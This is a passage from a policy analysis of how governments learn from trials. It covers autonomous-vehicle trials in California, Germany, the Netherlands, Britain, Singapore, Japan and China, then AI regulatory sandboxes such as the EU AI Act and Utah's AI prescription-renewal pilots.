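Companies know more about their vehicles than anyone else, so a regulator that ignored their comments would write worse rules. They were right about disengagement counts, and they caught practical mistakes in the DMV's draft. For example, the deadline for forwarding a police notice would have run from when the officer issued it, even if the notice was still in the mail.

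Regulators also imposed costs on the industry and rejected some of its major arguments. The DMV estimates that its new rules will cost businesses about $5.8 million in the first year. In its 2024 decision, the CPUC rejected the argument of Zoox and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association that requiring stoppage reports exceeded the commission's authority over passenger safety. Waymo wanted the reports to cover only stops with a passenger aboard, but the commission included empty cars because they might be on their way to someone who is waiting. It also let its staff add fields to the reporting forms without a new decision, over objections from Waymo and Cruise, which a commission captured by the industry would probably not have done.

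This defence is weakest on expertise, because regulators depend on companies' knowledge partly by choice. San Francisco's transportation authority calculated that the DMV's annual testing fee of $3,600 would pay for less than two days of staff time at $250 an hour. Fees from 30 companies would bring in about $100,000 a year, less than the cost of one full-time employee. The authority proposed higher fees and an independent panel to review safety cases at the companies' expense. The DMV did not change the fees, and it made consulting outside experts optional. It relied on the industry consortium's guidance for the safety case and declined to require UL 4600, a published safety standard that both the Teamsters and San Francisco had recommended.

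### Verdicts

| Channel | Best evidence | What would show capture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The DMV says it loosened many provisions after manufacturers objected | Evidence that the loosened rules made driving less safe and that the DMV's reasons were a pretext | Influence shown |
| Secrecy | Waymo's suit and the confidentiality claims at the CPUC | A regulator that kept data secret against its own reading of the law | Influence shown |
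| Access in Arizona | Uber's emails with the governor's office | A safety rule that the state dropped or rejected for Uber | Influence shown over publicity, not over rules |
| Career moves | Several senior officials worked on both sides | A decision that changed because of a past or future employer | Neither shown |
| Bars on local rules | The state laws themselves | A record of companies securing the bars against the public's interest | Neither shown |

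The drafting of the DMV's rules comes closest to what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, since the public is still better off with the rules than without them. The DMV repeatedly moved toward the companies' position, and says it did so because of their comments. Showing weak capture would also require evidence that these changes harmed the public, which nobody can measure until the new rules have been in use for a while.

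The DMV could test part of this by asking two or three companies for the full evidence behind their safety cases and having outside engineers compare it with the descriptions already on file. If the descriptions left out serious problems, the department would know it had given up too much.

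## Trial laws in Europe and Asia

California kept its disengagement rule for more than a decade, partly because no law set a date for the DMV to review it. Some other governments tried to avoid this problem when they set up their trials. Germany required its transport ministry to evaluate the new rules and inform parliament. Singapore gave its trial rules an expiry date, so the government would have to renew them, replace them or let them lapse. Neither method has led to much learning so far. Germany had few or no vehicles to evaluate, and Singapore extended its rules.

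### Germany

Germany legalized Level 3 driving in 2017, allowing drivers to look away from the road while the system drove. The transport ministry had to evaluate the new rules after the end of 2019, and the Bundesregierung (federal government) reported the results to parliament in *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021). There was nothing to evaluate, because the authorities had approved no car with such a system and, as far as the government knew, no manufacturer had applied.

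The likely reason was that no suitable technical rule existed yet. A Level 3 system could reach German roads only if it met an international regulation or received an EU exemption, and nobody had applied for an exemption. The first suitable regulation, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping on motorways, took effect on 22 January 2021, more than a year after the date set for the evaluation.

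The German government filled the gap by describing trials and laws in Japan, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, the drafting work at the UN, and German research projects. The report has about half a page on Germany's own experience with the law and about seven pages on the research projects. The review was reasonable, but experts could have written it without any trial law.

The report also came too late to shape the next law. The government's bill on Level 4 driving was already before parliament on 9 March 2021, five weeks before the report appeared, and the Bundestag passed it on 20 May. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), the transport committee argued that the technology was developing fast and that Germany needed to go beyond the trials already possible, but neither point was a finding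 from those trials.

Germany's 2021 law created two kinds of permission for Level 4 vehicles. For regular service, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) must approve the vehicle and a state authority must approve the area where it will run. For trials, the KBA can grant a test permit. Owners of vehicles in regular service must store data on events such as crashes, near-misses and evasive manoeuvres, and the KBA can demand this data.

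Five years later, no vehicle in Germany had the first kind of permission, a Level 4 operating permit, according to figures that the parliament's research service requested from the KBA in April 2026 (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). The KBA had approved about 250 test vehicles for Level 3 or Level 4 functions, but no company had turned a Level 4 pilot into a regular service. The rules for storing data on near-misses therefore applied to no vehicles in regular service. The KBA publishes a list of its test permits, but the list doesn't show how well the cars drove.

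The 2021 law also has an evaluation clause. In an answer to members of the Bundestag, the government said that the ministry would evaluate the rules "after the end of 2023" and report the results. This wording sets no deadline for the evaluation.

It seems to have taken advantage of this. In April 2024 the German Road Safety Council (DVR (2024)) asked for the results of pilot projects on vehicle data to feed into the evaluation early. In December 2024 the government's strategy, *Die Zukunft fährt autonom* (Bundesregierung (2024)), still described the evaluation as a future task. On 15 April 2026 the association of Germany's technical inspection companies sent the ministry a paper on evaluating the ordinance that implements the law, according to the TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung der AFGBV* (2026), an entry in the lobbying register. In May 2026 the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages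 reviewed studies of the legal obstacles, using one from a regional research network, one from the Fraunhofer research organisation and a position paper from the inspection industry. They would presumably have used the official evaluation if it had been available.

Public transport operators did learn some practical lessons from Germany's trials. They found that a software update meant only to improve comfort might force them to have the whole system reassessed. Their association said the pilots had made this problem clear, and asked for an exception for updates that don't affect safety. The government had already promised to speed up the procedure for updates. If a later ordinance makes this change and cites the pilots, it will pass the four-step test for learning. The lesson would be procedural, and companies would welcome it. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*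 (2026), a paper from the digital industry's association, also asks for simpler procedures and an end to duplicate checks.

These trials received substantial public funding. Three German federal ministries spent about €642 million on research and development between 2016 and the end of 2024, by which time the country had 26 test sites. Individual projects publish their results. For example, a 58-month project on self-driving shuttles in Friedrichshafen and Mannheim released its final report in early 2026. But the federal government gave itself until 2030 to publish the best practices from the projects it funded, so a city planning a shuttle service before then may have to search for the reports one by one.

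Level 3 cars eventually reached German buyers, but the government still couldn't evaluate them properly. The KBA approved systems from Mercedes-Benz, which now work at up to 95 km/h, and from BMW, which work at up to 60 km/h. Both companies sold them as an option for about €6,000. Neither the KBA nor the Federal Statistical Office knows how many cars have one. In early 2026 both companies announced they were dropping the option because it cost too much and too few customers wanted it. The KBA could have learned much more from these cars if manufacturers had been required to report how many they sold and how far the systems drove.

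### Europe's limit on driverless vehicles

The EU tried to learn from a limited number of vehicles, much as the United States does with exemptions. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get EU-wide approval for Level 4 vehicles, but only in small series of up to 1,500 a year. In July 2022, Commissioner Thierry Breton told the European Parliament that this limit would let the Commission quickly gain experience with the first commercial vehicles and develop rules for larger series by July 2024.

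The limit was still in force in May 2026. In position papers reviewed by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the association of German transport companies reported that the industry saw the small-series rule as an obstacle to wider use, and the parts supplier Continental called for extending approval to large series. If the limit discourages companies from building driverless vehicles at all, regulators won't get the evidence they want before raising it.

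This argument is plausible but hard to prove, since no company in Germany had come close to the limit. Developers may have stayed away because the technology wasn't ready, or because they preferred to test in the United States and China. Either way, Breton's timetable had the same weakness as Germany's evaluation clause, because it depended on a date and the vehicles didn't arrive in time.

### The Netherlands

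On paper, the Netherlands has the best process for turning trial results into permanent rules. Its experiment law, in force since July 2019, allows tests of vehicles with no driver inside. When an experiment ends, the vehicle authority (RDW) sends the transport minister an evaluation, so the minister can decide whether to allow the system permanently and on what conditions. The infrastructure ministry had promised during the 2016 public consultation that the experiments would eventually lead to permanent rules.

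The law took three years. The consultation ended in September 2016, the Council of State gave its advice in June 2017 (Staatscourant, *Advies Raad van state inzake het ontwerp van een voorstel van wet*, 2018), and the law took effect two years after the advice. Technology can change a lot in three years, which is one reason to give regulators a general power to grant exemptions instead of passing a new law for each type of trial.

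Around the time the law took effect, the ministry had researchers review whether the Dutch system for approving tests was safe, attractive to companies and good for learning. They read documents, interviewed experts, and compared the system with those in other countries and with how regulators approve new medical devices. They found that the Netherlands had deliberately put safety first, while the United States and Britain used simpler checks and relied more on holding companies to account afterwards. This was again expert review, and the researchers could say little about what experiments under the new law had taught anyone because the law was so new.

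There is little sign that the experiments produced the promised rules. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Kamerbrief voortgang voertuigautomatisering* (2026), a progress letter to parliament, gives a history of Dutch policy on automated transport. It mentions the experiment law but no completed experiment under it, and no evaluation that changed a rule. The ministry is working on another testing law rather than permanent rules. It would widen the scope for exemptions, settle the role of the safety driver, and let the authorities involved share data. The law is behind schedule, and in May 2026 the ministry aimed to start a public consultation by the end of the year.

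The ministry is also preparing new pilots in public transport and freight. It published the tender on 18 March 2026 and expected to choose the companies that year. A safety driver will supervise each vehicle, either from inside or remotely. The ministry and the agencies involved wrote down in advance what they want to learn:

- how automated vehicles will affect Dutch society and traffic;
- what changes to roads and traffic management they will need;
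- how national law should fit with international rules;
- how government bodies must reorganize to do their jobs.

Few trials have had such a list, and the third and fourth questions could lead directly to changes in law or practice. But the list has no question about whether the vehicles are safer than human drivers. The minister wrote that the ministry is acting on the internationally shared assumption that the technology will make traffic safer. A small pilot with safety drivers couldn't test this assumption, since comparing injury rates would take millions of driverless miles, so the ministry shouldn't later cite the pilots as evidence that the vehicles are safe.

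### When a European exemption leads to a rule

The Dutch government has a stronger case that trials influenced the rules for driver-assistance systems. Under EU law, a country can approve a new technology that existing rules don't cover, then ask the other member states to accept it. The approval may be limited in time or number. Once the EU grants such an exemption, legislators must update the rules. BMW and Ford received exemptions for advanced assistance systems in 2024, and a UN regulation covering hands-free driving and automatic manoeuvres on motorways has applied since September 2025.

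American exemptions carry no duty to update the rules. When Nuro's exemption ran out, NHTSA did not have to revise the standard on low-speed vehicles. The European procedure makes an exemption much more likely to lead to a rule, but that rule may simply permit what the exemption already allowed. The new regulation came little more than a year after the BMW and Ford exemptions, which can't have left much time to study how the cars performed on the road.

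A further version of the regulation extends automatic manoeuvres to all roads. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat says it contributed important findings from a Dutch test programme with such a system, to make sure it would work in Dutch conditions. This is the most specific link between a trial and an international rule in the Dutch record, though the ministry doesn't say which requirement changed.

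An expert investigation also influenced the same regulation. In 2019 the Dutch Safety Board warned that assistance systems were immature and that drivers didn't understand them well enough. The Netherlands then pressed for rules that keep the driver involved, and the ministry credits this effort for the strict UN requirements on systems that monitor the driver's attention. Like the American investigators after the death in Tempe, the board could examine why things went wrong, which is rarely covered in trial reports.

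Austria has a contact point that helps companies apply for tests and publishes a yearly report. *Monitoringbericht 2024*, from the agency AustriaTech, records ten test applications that year and the government's third amendment to the ordinance on automated driving. Regular contact with testers may help the government keep the rules up to date. But the 2024 amendment dealt with which uses companies may test, so it is evidence that regulators learned how to run trials, but not when to end them.

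### Britain

Britain allowed trials with hardly any law specific to them. The government concluded in 2015 that existing law permitted testing as long as a driver or operator was ready to take control, and it published a code of practice instead of creating a permit. The code, revised in 2019 and 2022, asks companies to train their test drivers, insure and maintain the vehicles, and record data that investigators could use after a crash. Companies didn't have to file anything like California's annual reports, so officials had no national set of trial data to cite when they wrote a law.

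Britain relied on a legal review to develop its rules on automated driving. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, carried out the review from 2018 to 2022. They held three public consultations and published 75 recommendations in January 2022. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows their scheme closely. Under the Act, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and a person sitting in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the system's driving.

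These results clearly came from expert review, though people might credit them to trials. Test driving could not settle the central question of who should be responsible when a car with no human driver speeds or runs a red light. Trials could have helped more with questions such as how quickly a distracted person can take back control, but the commissions could draw on published research in simulators and test cars for these.

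The Act also sets the level of safety without any figures from British trials. The government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a sensible goal, and stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes crashes by drunk and reckless people. But someone still has to turn it into a test, which will require data on both automated vehicles and careful, competent human drivers.

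The Act does more than the old code to produce such data. The government must monitor the performance of authorised vehicles and publish a report every year. It can also issue permits for automated passenger services. In deciding whether to grant one, it must consider whether the service would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers. Permit holders must publish reports on what they do for these passengers. California's CPUC also collected data on wheelchair-accessible rides, but it didn't require companies to show that others would learn from their services.

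In June 2025 the government moved the first passenger pilots forward to spring 2026, but still planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The pilots came too late to influence the Act, but they could still influence the detailed regulations. The schedule leaves 14 to 21 months to run services, collect the results, and draft and approve the rules. In that time, officials could learn how often vehicles get stuck or how blind passengers find them, but probably not how often the vehicles injure someone.

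### Singapore

Singapore made the most deliberate use of an expiry date. In 2017 parliament let the transport authorities exempt self-driving trials from ordinary traffic law under special rules that would last five years. Companies needed authorisation, insurance and a data recorder in each vehicle, and had to keep records and report accidents. The government said that when the five years were up, it would either propose permanent legislation or ask to extend the trial period.

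It extended the period, which may have been the right decision, since few vehicles were ready for regular service and the pandemic had disrupted trials everywhere. But the extension shows that an expiry date forces a government to decide only whether the rules should continue. An extension needs much less evidence and work than a permanent law. It also offends nobody, because companies can keep testing and critics can still hope for stricter rules.

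Singapore's tests became harder in stages. A vehicle had to pass an assessment on a closed track before it could go on public roads with a safety driver, and it faced further assessments before the authorities relaxed the conditions. The German federal government's 2021 evaluation describes Singapore's test centre, which belongs to a partnership with Nanyang Technological University and the German inspection company TÜV Süd and can expose a vehicle's sensors to heavy rain. The authorities also enlarged the public test area, from a business district in 2015 to the whole west of the island in 2019.

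A staged system gives the regulator information at the right moment, because a company has to show its results before it can expand. It resembles the staged caps that Fraade-Blanar and Kalra proposed for American exemptions, but it uses performance on a test track instead of a crash rate. A vehicle can be tuned to the track, however, so one that copes with artificial rain and a dummy pedestrian there may still stop in front of a fire engine on a public road.

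In 2019 Singapore published a provisional national standard, Technical Reference 68, which covers driving behaviour, safety, cybersecurity and data formats. Specialists from companies, universities and government wrote it. Some of them had worked on the trials and probably used what they had seen there, but it is hard to separate what came from the trials from what came from their general expertise. The standard appeared three years before the trial rules were due to expire, so the expiry date can't have been the main reason for it.

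Singapore's timetable also slipped. According to the German evaluation, Singapore planned larger pilots in industrial areas and regular autonomous bus services, with safety drivers, from 2022. The transport authority did not choose Grab and ComfortDelGro to run autonomous shuttles in the residential district of Punggol until September 2025.

### Japan

Japan moved from road trials to a permanent permit for driverless services without relying on an expiry date. In 2016 the National Police Agency published guidelines for tests with a driver, and it later set conditions for remotely supervised tests. Companies running the remote tests needed permission from the local police, who could check the route and emergency plans.

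Japan then changed its law to allow Level 3 cars from April 2020, and Honda put one on the market in March 2021. According to the German evaluation, Japan's technical requirements for these cars largely matched the criteria that the UN adopted in June 2020. International experts therefore probably contributed more to these requirements than Japan's own road trials did. In April 2023 a further amendment created a permit for Level 4 services with no driver. Operators must appoint someone to supervise the vehicles and apply to the prefecture's public safety commission, which consults the local mayor.

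The first service under this permit started in May 2023 in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture. Small electric carts run at about 12 km/h along a path on a former railway line. The town had hosted trials for years, first with a person on board and later with one remote operator supervising up to three carts. The project shows how a local trial can prepare operators for a permit. They knew the path, were known to the police and the mayor, and had practised the kind of remote supervision that the new permit required.

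The evidence of learning at the national level is more mixed. An expert panel set up by the National Police Agency spent several years designing the permit and published its reports. The panel had access to the companies running trials, but it also studied foreign laws and had to answer legal questions, such as who must help an injured person when the vehicle has no driver. Trials contributed to the 2023 law, though the panel developed much of it.

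Eiheiji also shows that a slow service on a quiet path can leave common hazards undiscovered. In October 2023, after years of trials and five months of driverless service, one of the carts hit an unattended bicycle. Nobody was hurt. Investigators found that the image-recognition software hadn't learned to recognize a bicycle without a rider from that angle, although bicycles are among the most common objects on Japanese streets. The operators retrained the software and resumed service in March 2024.

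### China

China first let its cities experiment and then used their experience in national rules. Beijing issued rules for road tests in December 2017 and Shanghai followed in March 2018. A month later, three national ministries published common rules. Companies had to report on their tests every six months and again at the end. The cities then sent the ministries at least a summary of the results, which national regulators in the United States often don't get.

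Beijing also published annual reports on its tests, but the authorities did not release most company reports. Outside researchers can therefore track the program's growth much more easily than they can check how safely the vehicles drove.

The ministries replaced the common rules in 2021. The new version covered motorways, allowed companies to carry passengers and goods in demonstrations, and encouraged cities to accept each other's test results. Companies had complained about repeating the same tests in every city, and the ministries had several years of local practice to learn from. This is fairly good evidence of procedural learning, but it is less clear that the tests changed any national requirement on how a vehicle must drive.

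In November 2023, four Chinese ministries launched a national pilot for admitting Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles to the market. Its stated purposes include supporting new laws and technical standards. A carmaker applies with a company that will operate the vehicles, and the vehicles must pass tests and a safety assessment before getting limited road access. The ministries chose nine groups in June 2024. On 15 December 2025, they granted the first permits for conditional automation (Level 3), to one model each from Changan and the BAIC brand Arcfox.

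The permits let Changan's car drive itself only in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, at up to 50 km/h, and Arcfox's only on certain roads in Beijing, at up to 80 km/h. The partner companies operate the cars, so the ministries know who has them and can get data on how they perform. Germany, by contrast, approved Mercedes and BMW systems for sale to anyone and then lost track of them. Customers wait longer under China's method, but regulators can learn much more from it, provided that officials analyse the data and publish at least a summary.

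China's regulators have also reacted to crashes faster than to reports. Three people died in a Xiaomi car in March 2025, and within three weeks the industry ministry met with carmakers and told them to stop exaggerating what their driver-assistance systems could do. The driver had been using driver assistance, not an ADS, but the quick response to a crash resembles what happened in San Francisco.

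### Evaluation duties, expiry dates and uptake

| | Trial instrument | What companies had to report | Official evaluation | Effect on later rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Test permits under the 2021 law | Incident data on request, for vehicles in regular service | One in 2021 on the 2017 rules; the one on the 2021 law apparently unfinished in spring 2026 | Practical lessons about updates and approvals, no clear citation in a rule |
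| Netherlands | Experiment law of 2019 | Results for an evaluation after each experiment | An early review of the approval process | None clear from the experiment law; a separate test programme informed a UN rule on driver assistance |
| Britain | Code of practice from 2015, passenger permits from 2026 | No regular reports under the code; published reports under the permits | None required under the code | The 2024 Act rests mainly on the Law Commissions' review |
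| Singapore | Five-year rules of 2017, later extended | Accidents and operating records | No general duty to publish one | Extensions, and a provisional standard by an expert committee |
| Japan | Police guidelines and permission for road tests | Details of the test plan, and accidents | Reports by an expert panel | The 2023 permit, with trials as one source among several |
| China | City permits, then a national pilot from 2023 | Reports every six months | Annual reports in Beijing | The 2021 national test rules |

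An evaluation duty makes a ministry produce a written report, which helps outsiders even when nobody has used the law. The German report of 2021 showed that the country had a Level 3 law but no Level 3 cars, which outsiders could easily have missed. An expiry date is better at forcing a decision, but the government can decide without publishing its evidence. A law could combine the two by letting a trial continue only after the government publishes the evaluation. Germany may be moving in this direction with its 2025 ordinance on remotely driven vehicles, which is initially limited to five years.

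Neither method helps when there are too few vehicles. Germany's 2017 law had none to evaluate, its 2021 law had none in regular service, and the Dutch experiment law has produced few results. NHTSA dropped AV STEP because it expected few companies to join. An evaluation clause should therefore depend on use as well as time, for example by requiring a report after three years or a million kilometres, whichever comes first. If the time runs out first, the ministry should have to explain why so few companies took part.

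Japan and China went furthest in moving from trials to permits, and they seem to have relied less on deadlines than on planning the next stage in advance. This comparison is weak evidence, because Japan also wanted self-driving services to address a shortage of drivers in rural areas, and China treats the technology as an important industry. Both governments might have issued the permits even if the trials had taught them little.

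### The UN regulation of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation that covers automated driving systems in general. Before the vote, the Dutch ministry expected it to take effect in December 2026 or January 2027. Manufacturers can then apply for approval in countries that use UN vehicle regulations, including EU members, Britain and Japan. The regulation covers more uses than the EU's own rules, which allow only four. The forum has also changed its older regulations to allow vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

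The regulation sets few fixed limits on vehicle performance. It mainly requires manufacturers to make a safety case, manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, monitor vehicles in service, and report problems. Authorities check manufacturers' claims with audits and tests on tracks and roads.

Government delegates and industry experts drafted the regulation over several years. One group worked on what an automated vehicle should be able to do and another on how to verify it. In 2021 the German government described this process as slow but transparent, because the UN publishes the working documents. Readers can therefore check a claim that a national trial shaped the regulation by looking for the document in which a delegation presented the trial's results and the clause that changed afterwards.

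The governments' own claims are much vaguer. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat says the regulation came about partly thanks to Dutch technical expertise and practical experience, and it makes a similar claim about the EU's rules of 2022. It names no trial, result or requirement in either case. The claim is believable, since Dutch officials have handled test applications for a decade and surely brought what they knew to the meetings. But the ministry does not distinguish their expertise from evidence produced by trials.

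The earlier UN regulation on lane keeping gives a reason for doubt. It originally limited Level 3 systems to 60 km/h. Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h and allowing automatic lane changes before any authority in Germany had approved a car with a 60 km/h system. The forum later agreed to the higher speed. German delegates could cite engineering work and studies of how drivers take back control, but no experience with approved cars, even at 60 km/h.

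The national trials could hardly have supplied numerical limits for the new regulation. Germany had about 250 test vehicles, mostly spread over many projects, and the countries didn't collect mileage and incidents in the same way. The large driverless fleets were in the United States and China, which don't approve vehicles under the UN's system. This may help explain why the drafters asked manufacturers to prove case by case that their vehicles were safe instead of setting a maximum crash rate.

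The duty to report on vehicles in service could produce better evidence than the trial laws did. It applies to every approved vehicle for as long as the vehicle is on the road, so it doesn't depend on companies joining a pilot. Its value will depend on whether approval authorities collect mileage as well as incidents and share both with each other. If they don't share, a fault that appears twice in France, twice in Japan and once in Britain could look like chance in each country.

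## What AI sandboxes ask participants and regulators to record

Several governments now hope to learn about AI products, as they did with self-driving cars. They use sandboxes, supervised programs in which companies try a product under relaxed or adapted rules for a limited time. The Utah Department of Commerce, for example, says it will use year-long AI pilots to gather data "before making permanent changes to state law". The main programs differ in what companies must record and who is supposed to act on the records.

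| Program | Status in late 2026 | What has to come out | Who is supposed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Compulsory for member states from August 2027 | An exit report on each company and a yearly report on each sandbox | National authorities and the European Commission |
| Utah's mitigation agreements | In use since 2024 | Monthly reports and a final report from each company | The state's AI office, then the legislature |
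| US SANDBOX Act | Introduced in Congress in 2025 | Reports of harm, and a list of the rules waived | The White House science office, then Congress |
| Britain's AI Growth Lab | Proposed in 2025 | Whatever each licence requires | Ministers, who could make a relaxed rule permanent |

### What financial sandboxes achieved

Financial regulators have used sandboxes longer than anyone else. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one in 2016, and the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 in 57 jurisdictions.

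The best-measured effect of regulatory sandboxes is that they help firms raise money. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, estimated this effect by using differences in when British firms entered the FCA's sandbox. After entering, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by half, probably because acceptance reassures investors and firms spend less on working out the rules. The FCA also judged its program partly by whether firms attracted investment. In its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), it said that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group were heading for a wider launch, and that at least 40% of the group had received investment.

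These figures don't measure what the FCA learned. Rule changes that clearly came from a sandbox are harder to find, though Malaysia has a plausible example. In 2017 its central bank let money-transfer firms test remote identity checks, and later that year it issued rules allowing such checks. The speed suggests that the bank already favoured the change and used the tests to settle the details.

### The EU's sandboxes

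The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox working by 2 August 2026. Amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They also let the Commission's AI Office set up a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

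Member states therefore do not have to have a sandbox yet, and how many exist depends on the definition. Spain built one for the AI Act and admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025. France's data protection authority has run what it calls a sandbox since 2021, but the program gives companies advice and does not relax any rules. Spain has already published 16 guides to complying with the act, based on its pilot. The guides help companies follow the law, which is useful but different from finding out whether the law is right.

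When a company leaves a sandbox, the national authority must write an exit report on what the company did, the results and what was learned. The company can use it to help show that its product complies. The Commission may read the report only if the company agrees, and the public may read it only if the company and the authority both agree. A company whose trial went badly can therefore keep the most detailed account of it from the people who might revise the law.

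The annual reports are more promising. Each authority must report incidents and lessons from its sandbox to the AI Office, recommend changes to the act where relevant, and publish the report or a summary. California's DMV had no such duty to review its disengagement rule.

However, the first annual report isn't due until a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that just meets the deadline for opening one will report in August 2028. By then, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will have applied for eight months, since the European Parliament gives their start date as 2 December 2027. The reports could still influence later revisions.

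The delay also weakens the incentive to join. A company that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the act, although it remains liable for any damage it causes. But until December 2027, the act imposes few duties that a maker of hiring software could be fined for breaching. NHTSA's AV STEP program had a similar problem.

Companies may also test some high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox for up to six months, and can extend the test once by the same length. They need an approved plan and, in most cases, the participants' consent. They must report serious incidents and tell the authority how the test ended. The public can't see the registered details of a test unless the company agrees.

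On 4 December 2026, the Council of the EU announced a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes of every kind. It includes guidance on collecting and analysing results and encourages governments to evaluate sandboxes in similar ways, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) sees the Commission's September draft as a quiet attempt to simplify rules from the bottom up. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the whole AI Act as a space for perpetual experiment, which makes the law less stable. Companies might accept that instability if the experiments improved the rules, but the Act gives them little assurance that anyone will use the results.

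### Utah's agreements

Utah has gone further than the EU in letting AI do something the law normally reserves for people. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies. These agreements can waive particular rules, reduce fines or allow time to fix a violation. The first ones covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

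The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The AI then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a monthly report with:

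- the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied;
- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed;
- complaints and the observations of Doctronic's own physicians;
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases.

Doctronic must also report any adverse health outcome it becomes aware of, and file a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end. Physician review loosens in three phases under the agreement. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks every decision afterwards, and in the third phase physicians check random samples. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which may be the current plan.

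The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which regulates the state's physicians, complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials invited the board to review the pilot's data with them and said the program exists to gather data and report findings to the legislature. The office and the board later set up a joint working group.

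Utah's AI office negotiates the waiver, supervises the company and reports on how the trial went. The legislature makes the final decision, as a separate body did in McCray and colleagues' five programs, but it relies on an assessment from the office that approved the pilot. Outside reviewers could help, and the office has started an independent review of Doctronic's results. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the pilots the office launched in October 2026 have outside evaluators.

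One of those pilots lets an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla differs from Doctronic's in ways that suggest the office learned from its earlier pilot. Nolla's 12 months start when patients can use the product, while Doctronic's started when the parties signed. Nolla can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm, and outside auditors vetted by the office may receive patient-level data with identities removed. The office also relaxed its publicity rule. Doctronic needed written approval to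 mention its agreement in promotional material, but Nolla may publicize its own as long as it doesn't imply state endorsement. Given what happened in finance, that permission could be valuable to a young company.

### Five months of prescription renewals

In May 2026 Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report them as percentages. The table scales them to 1,000 requests, though the pilot handled far fewer.

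| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and a second was satisfied without it | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician was satisfied | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician agreed that it should | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

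The first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and counting the second physician's opinion raises this to 97%. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the AI's score. If a second physician had also checked some of the cases where the first agreed with the AI, the results would have shown how often the first had missed something.

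Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. An agreement rate also has much the same weakness as a disengagement rate, because it rises if reviewers become more trusting. Utah did ask how much each disagreement mattered, a question California's DMV neglected. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, Doctronic rated the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate".

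The office had received no report of a serious safety incident by then. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because by the formula used earlier for crash-free miles, 250 patients without a serious harm would rule out only a rate above about 1.2%, or one in 83. For the first 100 acne patients, the limit is about one in 33. In both cases, a physician approves each prescription first, so a clean record is evidence only of the AI's safety under human supervision, much as with California's test mileage.

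The status report also says that the office and Doctronic changed the scope of the data "by mutual agreement". They put safety measures first and left economic and public health outcomes for later, so the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Starting with safety is sensible, but Utah approved the pilot largely because many residents struggle to see a doctor, and if the pilot ends early, the state may never find out whether it helped them.

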